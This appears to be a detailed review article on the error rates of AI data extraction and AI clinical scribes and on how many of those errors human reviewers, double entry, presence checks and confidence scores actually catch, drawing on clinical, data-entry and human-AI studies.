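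The project had stricter safeguards than most. Every value that required a graded judgement had to come with an exact quotation from the paper, and a program compared numbers with the text. Even so, the size and label in one record came from a sentence about a different dataset. In other records, the model had accepted a paper's description of its own data as "real-world", although the project's rules defined the term more narrowly. In both kinds of error, the quotation was present but did not support the value. In an earlier round of checking, the researchers changed at least one value in 31 of 68 records. They did not log how many values they changed in each record, so the error rate per value in that round is unknown.

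### Valid structure, wrong values

Goh and Mueller used their four datasets to measure an answer's accuracy separately from its structure. They tested five models in structured-output mode, compared the models' values with the corrected answer keys, and measured the share of fields that were right and the share of documents in which every field was right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the strongest models tested, though both now have successors.

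| Dataset | GPT-5, fields right | GPT-5, documents fully right | Gemini 3 Pro, fields right | Gemini 3 Pro, documents fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news and filings | 94.9% | 70.0% | 93.5% | 62.4% |
| Personal information | 97.9% | 46.0% | 97.9% | 44.0% |
| Insurance claims | 76.7% | 30.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% |
| Descriptions of data tables | 95.6% | 76.0% | 96.4% | 77.0% |

A format check that only tests the schema will find few errors here, because the schema already controls the output. Recurring errors included choosing the wrong date from several, attaching a real name to the wrong role, and overlooking information.

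Accuracy is lower for whole documents than for single fields mostly because every field in a document must be right. The personal-information schema has 56 categories. If each were right 97.9% of the time and errors were independent, only 0.979^56, or about 30%, of documents would be free of errors. GPT-5 reached 46%, so its errors must have been somewhat concentrated in the same documents. A firm that pays invoices or files claims one at a time needs the document figure, because a single wrong field can spoil the whole invoice or claim.

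### Rules written before language models

Clinical researchers tested automatic data checks long before they had language models. Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008), in *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, compared independent entries of the same data at one medical centre and found error rates from 2.3% to 26.9%. Alarms triggered by values that broke a constraint appeared to prevent only a small fraction of the errors. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding the original document, which can easily produce a value that breaks no constraint.

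Presence checks work better on omissions, the errors they are meant to catch. *Summary Page* is an observational study of a tool for clinical research databases, where omissions were common and tended to cluster. Staff corrected omitted data much more often when they used the tool. The researchers wanted a randomised trial to confirm the effect, but it is plausible that people fill more gaps when a tool shows them where the gaps are.

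How much a rule can reduce errors depends on their source. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. When staff searched medical records and copied out the relevant facts, 6.57% of values were wrong, compared with 0.74% for optical scanning. A single person typing from a form got 0.29% wrong, and the rate fell to 0.14% when two people typed the same form independently and a third resolved their differences.

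Finding and interpreting a fact in a medical record thus went wrong about 23 times as often as typing one from a form. Format rules and range limits suit typing errors, such as an extra digit, but do little to catch a blood pressure copied from the wrong visit. AI extraction replaces the person who searches the record, so the 6.57% error rate for record searches is a fairer human comparison than the 0.29% rate for typing. The comparison is still rough, because rates for record searches ran from 0.7% to almost 28%, and Garza and colleagues note that different ways of counting errors can by themselves change a rate by a factor of two or more.

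### What field-level scores add

Confidence scores are meant to direct reviewers to errors that the rules don't catch. Goh and Mueller, who work at the software company Cleanlab, tested its scoring method, CONSTRUCT, on their four datasets. CONSTRUCT calls a checking model five times, giving it the original prompt, the schema and the finished answer. Some calls score the whole document, some score each field, and some list the suspicious fields before giving an overall score. CONSTRUCT then combines the results into one score for the document and one for each field.

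The paper gives the example of an invoice for $1,530.00, dated February 12, 2024, whose extracted data wrongly lists the total as 1530.50 and the date as February 31. A format check that validates calendar dates would reject the date but accept the total, because 1530.50 is a valid number. CONSTRUCT gave both wrong fields low scores, 0.03 for the date and 0.16 for the total, while the correct supplier and currency got 0.99 and 0.98.

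The method combines the field scores using the harmonic mean, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score for each field. Low scores pull this mean down sharply, which is appropriate because one wrong field makes the document wrong, however good the others are. For the four scores above, the harmonic mean is about 0.10, whereas the ordinary average is 0.54. The final document score is the average of the harmonic mean and the other document-level scores, and was 0.18 in the example.

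On the scale from Kumar's invoice test, CONSTRUCT separated wrong documents from right ones better than the alternatives on every dataset and for all five models. Scores based on the models' own token probabilities varied widely from model to model. A checking model that scored only the whole document tended to miss errors in certain fields. Asking about all the fields in a single call worked less well than asking about each field separately, but separate calls are slow and expensive for a form with 50 fields.

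Even with better ranking, a firm still has to decide how much to review. Goh and Mueller describe firms in which people handle the 1–5% of cases with the lowest trust and accept the rest. On their benchmark, even the best result left at least one error in 23% of documents. With perfect ranking, reviewing 5% of the benchmark documents would reach only about 22% of the faulty ones (5/23). The firms' documents may be much easier than the benchmark's, but a firm would need to measure its own error rate before choosing to review so few.

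CONSTRUCT also works from the same input as the model it checks, so the caterer's misread €7,310 would probably get through.

### Omissions in a note that has no blanks

Clinical notes pose a different problem because they are mostly free text, with no fixed number of facts. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors reviewed each pair, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers labelled a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note.

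Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%). Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations, at about 3.8 per note compared with 0.4. The percentages show a smaller gap because hallucinations are measured against note sentences and omissions against the much larger number of transcript sentences. The doctors rated 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

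Most of these omissions would leave no blank, so a presence check would miss them, even though omissions are the errors such checks are meant to find. If a patient mentions five symptoms and the note has four, the symptoms section still has text in it. A presence check could help only where the omission emptied a whole section. One of the prompts told the model to leave out any section for which the transcript had no information, so under that prompt even a missing section would not signal an omission. The hallucinations would be no easier to find with a rule-based check. The largest group, 82 of the 191, were fabrications, most often in the plan for the patient's care. Another 56 involved negation, and an incorrect "no" is as readable as a correct one.

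The rates are averages over 18 versions of the software, including some that did badly. One version, which first broke the transcript into separate facts, had 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 for a version that wrote the note in one step. A revised prompt then cut that second version's major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and its major omissions from 24 to 10. Asgari and colleagues state in their 2024 preprint that several of them worked at Tortus AI, a London company, and that the study tested the team's own software. They also cite an estimate that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The AI notes look no worse, although the two sets of researchers may have counted differently.

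*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. The rates may differ partly because researchers count different things. The 191 hallucinated sentences in Asgari and colleagues' study are 1.47% of all sentences, but they would affect 42% of the notes if each were in a different note.

Some hallucinations are wrong choices from a short list. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on operations to remove blood clots in stroke patients. Four models had hallucination rates of 23–25%. Errors about the side of the blocked vessel made up 44.74% of the hallucinations, and errors in the name of the reopened vessel made up another 30.70%. "Left" and "right" are equally well formed and plausible, so unless another field also recorded the side,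 a reader could find the mistake only by checking the original report.

### A better scribe leaves less for a presence check to find

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, built one that also received video from camera glasses. Ten pharmacists recorded simulated interviews about patients' medicines, with the packets in view. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a structured medication history from each of 100 test recordings, once with the video and once with the audio alone. The form contained 2,160 values in all. Omissions were visible in this study because the scribe labelled the omitted values as missing.

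| | Sound only | Video and sound |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 410 | 46 |
| Values marked as missing | 358 | 10 |
| Wrong values | 52 | 36 |
| Share of errors a presence check could find | 87% | 22% |
| Values still wrong if someone fills every gap correctly | 2.4% | 1.7% |

With audio alone, the AI scribe recorded the medicine's strength and form correctly only 28% of the time, because people rarely read a label aloud. It usually marked the value as missing, so a presence check would have caught most of these errors. Adding video removed nearly all the omissions but only 16 of the 52 wrong values, and the drop in wrong values could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose from 81% to 98%, while the share of errors that a presence check could find fell from 87% to 22%. A clinic that kept its old completeness check would see far fewer flags, but the check would miss most of the remaining errors.

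Other checks might have caught some of the 36 wrong values. In two cases the clinical note contradicted the dosing directions, and comparing those fields could have found the conflict. Nine were wrong dates of birth, which a clinic could compare with its patient register. Most of the rest look acceptable on their own. For example, the scribe recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg and replaced one drug in a combination product with another. It also entered "nil known" under allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns, which completed the form but was more dangerous than a blank.

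Pharmacists wrote the reference, and a second pharmacist reviewed it and flagged 45 values. Of these, 11 needed changing, partly because some entries were a matter of judgement. The pharmacists' first version was therefore better than the scribe's, though not perfect. The interviews were simulated, with good lighting and freshly printed labels, so the scribe might do worse in a clinic.

Menz and colleagues' scribe supplied a transcript and still images of the packets with its draft, and the researchers could use these to resolve all ten omissions. Unlike a busy pharmacist, they already knew which values were wrong. The study did not test how many of the 46 errors such a pharmacist would find.

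### When the conversation itself contains the error

A note can also match what the clinician heard and still be wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, with an interpreter who made 20 scripted mistakes. They played the recordings to two commercial AI scribes in August 2025. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes (55%) into its notes, and the other carried 12 (60%).

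In one scene, the patient had been ill for three months, but the interpreter said "more than three months", and that wording appeared in both notes. In another, a child's itchy throat became a burning throat in the interpreter's English and in both notes. A clinician who compared either note with the English half of the conversation would find that it matched. The values are plausible, so a range check would not flag them. Finding the mistakes would require someone who understood the Spanish.

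Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words reached the notes more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's. One scribe repeated eight of the ten mistakes in the patient's words and three of the ten in the clinician's, and the other repeated all ten and two. Sometimes a scribe recovered the original. When an interpreter left out a child's wheezing, one of the two notes still included it, presumably because the software had used the Spanish. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 scripted mistakes, and they also depend on a few borderline decisions. In one scene the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient answered no. Both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools. The researchers counted this as a case where the interpreter's mistake reached the note. If they had excluded such cases,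 the rates would have been 45% and 55%.

A correct entry can also hide a mistake. In one scene, the clinician advised two painkiller tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six hours, and the study counts this as a mistake that did not reach the note. The entry correctly records the clinician's advice but doesn't show what the patient was told.

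## Experiments with planted or known errors: how many do people find?

Researchers can measure how many errors a pharmacist or a clerk catches by planting errors in the work, or by using work for which they already have trusted answers. They did this with typed data long before language models, and the results are directly relevant to how well a reviewer can check a screen of filled fields.

### Typing a value again works better than looking at it again

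Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods of data entry, trained them, and had each student enter 30 data sheets. In single entry, students typed everything once. In visual checking, they also compared their entries with the paper sheets afterward. In double entry, they typed everything twice, and the computer showed where the two versions differed.

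The visual checkers left 2,958% more errors than the students who typed twice, or about 31 times as many. They did not do significantly better than students who typed once and checked nothing. Because of the leftover errors, 66% of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently the items of a questionnaire measure the same thing. Some of those values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

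Visual checking is a source check, because the right answer is on the paper beside the screen. So a source check can fail badly even when the person has the source and instructions to use it. Range limits would not have helped much either, since a 2 typed in place of a 4 is still an allowed answer.

The figure of 31 is uncertain because double entry leaves so few errors that a handful more would have lowered the ratio a lot. Visual checking's lack of a significant gain over single entry also doesn't prove that it finds no errors. But a small study from the same laboratory, *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (2011), found a similar gap, with visual checking leaving 25 times more errors than double entry.

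Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, used real errors from a Japanese kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed 560 case report forms, and the researchers found errors in 358 of the 104,720 fields (0.34%). They then compared double entry with a Japanese practice called reading aloud, in which one person reads the typed data while another follows along on the original form. They measured each method's detection rate when the same operator did the check and when a different one did.

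| Method | Different operator | Same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the data again | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Reading the data aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |

At an error rate of 0.34%, a batch of 10,000 fields has about 34 errors before checking. Retyping by a different operator would leave 4 of them, and reading aloud by the same operator would leave about 21. All four detection rates may be slightly too high, because the 358 errors don't include any that everyone missed. Retyping took 74.8 hours, compared with 57.9 for reading aloud.

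Retyping catches more errors than comparing by eye because a lapse in attention is less likely to let an error through. Someone who compares 7,310 on a screen with 1,310 on a page will miss the error if their mind wanders for a second. Someone who types the total from the page without seeing the earlier value may also lapse and type a wrong number, but it will rarely be the same wrong number, so the computer reports a mismatch and somebody looks again.

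Double entry catches errors only where the two typists make different mistakes. If their errors in the registry had been independent, the second typist would have also mistyped only about 0.3% of the entries the first got wrong, but the second typist missed nearly 12% of the first's errors. Presumably both typists misread some of the same handwriting, and some mismatches were resolved incorrectly. People also seem to repeat their own misreadings, since with either method a different typist found about 20 percentage points more of the errors than the original typist did.

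Double entry can fail when people settle mismatches. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 typed data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method, but whenever its users left an error, they had made the two entries match, sometimes by adding a new error. For example, if the form has a 2 and the planted value is 4, a student might correctly type 2, see the computer report a mismatch, and then change the 2 to a 4. This clears the warning but leaves the error in the data. The researchers suggest having a new person settle mismatches against the original sheet.

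Results for reading aloud are inconsistent. The small 2011 study found no significant difference between reading aloud and double entry, while Kawado and colleagues found a large one. In the 2019 experiment, students who read aloud alone were often much more accurate than students who read aloud with a partner, and on one type of data they were also more accurate than students who checked visually. Saying each value aloud forces a person to look at it, but they can still see the typed answer.

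Routine double entry may also remove fewer errors than these experiments suggest. In the pooled rates from Garza and colleagues, the second entry removes only about half of the errors. Those rates come from different offices, so the direct comparisons are better evidence about the methods, but the pooled rates may better reflect what an ordinary office achieves.

For AI extraction, the equivalent of double entry is to hide the model's value. The clerk with the caterer's invoice would see the scan and an empty box and type 1,310.00, which would not match the model's 7,310.00. Doing this for every field would lose most of the time the AI saves. It makes more sense for the few fields where an error is expensive, such as the total and the bank account number.

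### Full document, passages or an AI explanation

Most review screens show the AI's answer alongside something to check it against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, tested what reviewers should be given for that check. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to judge answers that a language model had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. Each article had five fields: the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

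The model's own 15 answers were all correct. To get wrong ones, the researchers asked it for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and level of detail. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that feeding increased breeding success by 35% and reduced predator sightings by 70%. On average, 30% of the answers each person saw were wrong.

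The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 54. One group could open the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the field and the AI's answer. The last group saw an explanation from a language model prompted to justify the answer. When the answer was wrong, the model sometimes explained why instead of justifying it, and the researchers kept those explanations.

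Irons and colleagues report how often each group accepted an answer and how often its judgements were correct, but their text gives no detection rates as numbers. It is possible to calculate approximate ones from the group means. Let d be the share of wrong answers that people reject and r the share of right answers that they reject. With 30% of answers wrong:

accuracy = 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3(1 − d)

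Subtracting the second line from the first removes r and leaves accuracy − acceptance = 0.6d − 0.3, which gives:

d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the PDF group this is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6, or about 74%. Putting d back into either line gives r.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
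| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Wrong answers detected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The calculated rates are approximate because the means are rounded and the 30% share of wrong answers is an average. But their order matches the paper's analysis, in which the explanation group was significantly worse at judging wrong answers than either other group.

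People who saw an AI explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers, while people with the article or the passages missed about a quarter or a fifth. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in confidence. The explanation group put more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, with a mean rating of 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 in the PDF group, but it trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted their articles or passages.

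Overall accuracy hides the problem because it also counts right answers that were accepted, and the explanation group accepted nearly all of them. The effect grows as errors become rarer. Suppose the three groups kept the same d and r on 1,000 answers, of which only 50 were wrong. The PDF group would find 37 of the 50 and be right on about 90% of the answers. The passage group would find 40 and be right on 84%. The explanation group would find only 20 but have the highest accuracy, 95%, the same as accepting every answer without reading it.

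In the same batch of 1,000, the passage group would also wrongly reject more of the 950 right answers, about 151 compared with 87 for the PDF group. The participants only marked answers as right or wrong and did not replace them, so these rejections did not themselves create new errors. In an office, somebody would have to look each one up. Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected an answer when the three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it.

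The kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers such as the location, but the PDF group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group on lists and summaries. An invoice total is a short answer, so a cropped image of it next to the extracted number may be enough to check it. To check the plan in a clinical note or the findings of a study, a reviewer probably needs the whole source.

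Some features of the design made the explanations look worse than they need to be. The researchers told the model to defend the answer it was given, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. An explanation that weighed the evidence fairly might mislead fewer people. The explanation group also could not open the article to check the answer against it. The 41% is a fair estimate for reviewers who rely only on a one-sided AI account, either because they don't have the document or because they never open it.

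### Evidence without a verdict

Irons and colleagues attribute the difference to who makes the decision. Retrieved passages save reviewers a search, but reviewers still make the judgement themselves. An explanation in favour of an answer also supplies the judgement, and research on automation suggests that people then disengage from the task.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found a similar pattern in a harder task. Prolific workers used online research to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. More careful raters had already labelled all 1,918 sentences. An AI assistant also searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict on each sentence with a confidence score. Overall, the assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual workers on 75.1%. But on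 the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, and people did better.

Jain and colleagues used those low-confidence sentences to compare ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. People who saw only search results and quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When the verdict was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for the unaided group, a difference that could be chance.

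No other condition achieved both. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right on 86% of the sentences where the assistant was right, the highest share in any condition, but where it was wrong they did significantly worse than people with no help. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this, nor did the on-screen warnings that the output could mislead. People in another condition saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This removed both the harm and the benefit, possibly because people ignored both arguments.

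"Wrong" in these percentages describes the assistant's verdict, and a wrong verdict could mean passing a false sentence or condemning a true one, so the percentages are not detection rates. The quotations could still be good when the verdict was wrong, which may be one reason the evidence did no harm. The experiment supports the claim that people shift towards the verdict they are shown, but it doesn't measure how many errors a firm's reviewers would miss.

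When the researchers repeated the evidence condition with more people per sentence, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the sentences where the AI's confidence was low, and a majority vote among them was right on 84.5%. Using the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and the assisted majority vote elsewhere gave 91.3% accuracy across the whole set, better than the AI alone. Human review improved accuracy even though the AI was more accurate on average, because the researchers had sent people the cases where the AI was weak.

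The benefit of the evidence did not last. The same pool of workers improved with practice, and in a later round unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set. In that round, showing them the assistant's evidence made no significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them the full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A firm that tests a review screen on new staff may have to test it again a few months later.

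### Citations on claims about data

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on citations for the numbers in a chatbot's answers. Their chatbot analyses records of visits to an online shop. When a user points at a number, a panel shows how the software arrived at it, for instance by selecting mobile visitors from South Africa and then counting how many put something in the basket. The researchers compared these citations with the program code that chatbots often show, and with no explanation.

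In each experiment, 90 people rated ten statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). All ten were right in the first experiment. In the second, four contained errors of a kind that AI analysis produces. According to one statement, the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, but the figure in the data was 1,844. Another gave the share of visits from email among people aged 45 to 70, but used the figure for all ages.

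| Average rating, second experiment | Citations | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Wrong statements | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

People with no explanation rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the right ones. They had nothing to check against, and a wrong but precise figure about email traffic sounds as plausible as a correct one. People who saw code rated the wrong statements close to the middle of the scale on average. The code contained enough information to find the errors, but 16 of the 30 people in that group were beginners at programming or had never done it. One of them wrote that the facts mostly matched the outputs and therefore appeared accurate.

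The strong result for citations came from a test in which the screen had already marked each wrong claim in red, along with the conflicting part of the analysis, so the −2.17 mostly measures whether people believe a correct warning. That matters because a check is no use if people ignore its warnings, but a program or a person has to find the error before anyone can mark it. Neither experiment tested a wrong claim that had a citation but no red mark, which is what a reviewer would see when the software had missed its own mistake.

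Law and colleagues also measured opinions rather than decisions, and they point out that someone who doubts a claim may still not know how to correct it. In Kawado's registry, the operator corrected an error by going back to the form and changing the number.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Most of the people in these experiments had no professional knowledge of the material, but Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on a task from their own work. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit a reply before "sending" it in the simulation.

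Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each faulty draft adequately, a detection rate of 25% to 35% per draft. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet in a survey afterwards, 75% agreed the drafts were safe to use, and 90% trusted them.

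Some physicians edited a faulty draft and still left the error in it. For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the AI's text unchanged. Since at least 13 failed to correct the error, between four and eight must have changed something else, perhaps the greeting or the tone. A clinic that used edits as evidence of careful review would have counted those replies as checked.

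The ketoacidosis and blood clot drafts show why this kind of review is hard. Both were readable replies to the patient's message, but they lacked a warning they needed. To notice that, a physician had to work out from the message alone what the reply should contain, much as a typist in double entry works from the form. Reading the draft first makes this harder, because the draft already contains an explanation of the symptoms. If physicians had to answer "How urgent is this message?" before seeing the draft, they would make the most important judgement independently, as in double entry. Biro and colleagues did not test this.

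With 20 physicians and four errors, the detection rates are rough estimates. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 11% to 47%. The choice of errors matters even more, because four others might have been much easier or harder to catch, and recruiting more physicians would not have reduced that uncertainty.

The one-in-three rate also can't be assumed to apply to clinical notes from AI scribes. A doctor who reviews a note was present at the consultation and may remember what the patient said, but a note is longer than a message, and the doctor has to recall what is missing from it. *From authoring to editing*, a 2026 article on how trainee doctors should use AI scribes, points out that review protects the patient only if the doctor is competent at it and actually does it. It argues that the published evidence covers neither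 condition, because studies of scribes in use mostly measure the time doctors spend on notes and how burdened they feel.

### How the test conditions affect the rates

Students and crowd workers probably find fewer errors than experienced staff would in the same material. Irons and colleagues expect professional data curators to accept AI explanations less readily than their participants did. The physicians' results are a reason not to rely too much on expertise, although finding those errors took medical judgement and not just a comparison of two numbers.

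The high share of errors, by contrast, most likely raised detection, because people who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. In the CSIRO experiment 30% of the answers were wrong, in the second citation experiment 40%, and among the patient messages 22%. Biro and colleagues suspected that vigilance had fallen even in their simulation, because most of the drafts were fine. In a batch where one field in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer could confirm dozens of values before finding the first mistake, and detection would probably be lower than in the experiments. Kawado's registry is the exception, with about one error in every 290 fields. Its operators still found 40% to 88% of the known errors, but they followed a procedure that made them read or type every value.

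How researchers make the errors also affects how many people find. The CSIRO participants saw some answers that were wrong throughout, such as one in which the AI placed a Scottish study in Alberta. A model's real mistakes are often smaller, like the 145 mg tablet that Menz's scribe recorded as 160 mg, and reviewers would probably miss more of them. The 15 wrong answers also came from only three articles on one subject, so even with 162 participants, the study cannot show how well its rates apply to contracts or invoices.

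Except in the registry, no patient or payment depended on these judgements. People may try harder when a mistake could hurt someone, which would make the experimental detection rates too low. But real reviewers also have backlogs and other duties, which most participants did not, and this could make the rates too high. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

The most important difference may be whether people look at the source. The CSIRO interface required a separate tick or cross for every answer. The researchers excluded a participant's responses on any article if the participant had not opened the PDF, or had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced participants who did this on two or more articles. These exclusions were sensible for comparing types of evidence, but they mean the 74% applies to people who opened the document. If a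 firm's reviewers open the scan for only half of the values, and find nothing in the other half, their detection rate falls to 37%.

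## Comparisons of reviewed AI work in real use

In real use, nobody knows in advance where the errors are, but researchers can still compare finished work with its source or run two ways of working side by side. In one careful side-by-side comparison, AI output that a person had checked did slightly better.

### AI extraction with a human verifier

For a systematic review, researchers gather the studies on a question and copy facts from each into tables. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested Claude on the copying step in six health reviews that were already under way, on topics such as bereavement care and hospital-acquired infections.

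Two teams extracted the same 9,341 items from 63 studies. In the human-only team, one person extracted the data and another checked them for completeness and accuracy. In the AI-assisted team, Claude extracted the data and a person made the same check. Adjudicators then compared the two versions without knowing which team had produced which. According to the slides *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024), one adjudicator looked up disagreements in the original article, decided which team was wrong and rated how serious the error was. Another reviewed those decisions, and a third settled any disagreements between the first two.

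| | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The times and the breakdown by kind of error come from Gartlehner (2025), a later version of the slides. A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if not corrected.

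This is good evidence that a checked AI draft can match checked human work. The AI-assisted team also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but in the review of nerve blocks it took 85 minutes per study, compared with 60 for the human-only team.

The two-point lead in accuracy is less certain than the published confidence intervals imply. The intervals do not overlap, but they are only as wide as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, and errors in items from the same study often occur together. Results also varied more between reviews than between teams. In Gartlehner's early figures for two of the reviews, the AI-assisted team got 5.5% of items wrong in one and 13.6% in the other, and the human-only team got 6.5% and 15.4%.

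Missed data were the most common error in both teams, even though both verifiers were supposed to check completeness. A presence check might not have caught the missed data. Gartlehner recommends telling the model to write "not reported" when it cannot find an item, so an overlooked item would still have text in its field.

About 75 fabricated items also got past the AI-assisted team's verifiers. In the table above, 3.3% of items were misplaced, miscalculated or fabricated, but one of the study's headline figures, a positive predictive value of 99.2%, sounds as if fewer than 1% of the extracted values were wrong. The calculation probably counted most wrong values as failures to extract the right one. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a similar study, defines its terms this way.

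### Why the verifier's detection rate remains unknown

People checked both teams' work at the end, so the comparison is mainly between a first draft by Claude and one by a person. Even if the verifiers had approved every value without looking, the AI-assisted team could still have done better than the other team.

We can't calculate the verifiers' detection rate d without the error rate e of Claude's unchecked drafts, and the results above describe only the finished tables. If the verifiers didn't make any correct values wrong, d is 1 − 9.0%/e. Gartlehner's slides say language models were 72% to 100% accurate in earlier tests of this task. The verifiers would have found about 68% of the errors if Claude's drafts were 72% accurate, and none if the drafts were already 91% accurate.

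In an earlier test of Claude 2 without a verifier, Gartlehner (2023) reported 96.3% accuracy on 160 items from ten articles. This is better than the verified work in the six reviews, but it doesn't establish how accurate that work was before verification, or that verification made it worse. The ten articles were a convenience sample of well-reported drug trials, and only three of the items were absent from them, so the model had little opportunity to invent data. Claude's answers also revealed 21 minor errors in the human reference, including a standard deviation of 11.1 that someone had typed as 1.1.

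The adjudicators went back to the articles to settle disagreements, so if both teams overlooked the same footnote, the item probably counted as correct. The 2026 protocol states that its adjudicator will not check items on which the teams agree. The true error rates in the six reviews were therefore probably somewhat above 9.0% and 11.0%.

A study of human extraction measures checking more directly. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, had 100 postgraduate students extract data from published trials and then double-check the data. The error rate per trial fell from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug treatments and from 59.90% to 39.54% for other treatments, so the check removed about a third of the faulty extractions. If a single wrong number made a trial count as faulty, the students may have caught a larger share of the individual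 errors, because fixing one of two mistakes in a trial would not have changed the count.

### Newer models

The six reviews used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models probably write better drafts, which should raise the accuracy of the finished tables. But as errors become rarer, the verifiers could catch a smaller share of them.

Replications still seem to be in progress. Under the 2026 protocol, researchers will repeat the two-team design with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children. They also plan to compare Claude's output before human verification with the adjudicated answers, to test whether the model can correct itself. The same comparison could show what the human verifier added, at least for the items on which the teams disagree. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng,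 Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to randomly assign people either to verify AI extractions or to do double extraction by hand. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer-running study within Cochrane reviews that can add new AI tools as they appear.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children, but they paired two models with each other rather than with a human verifier.

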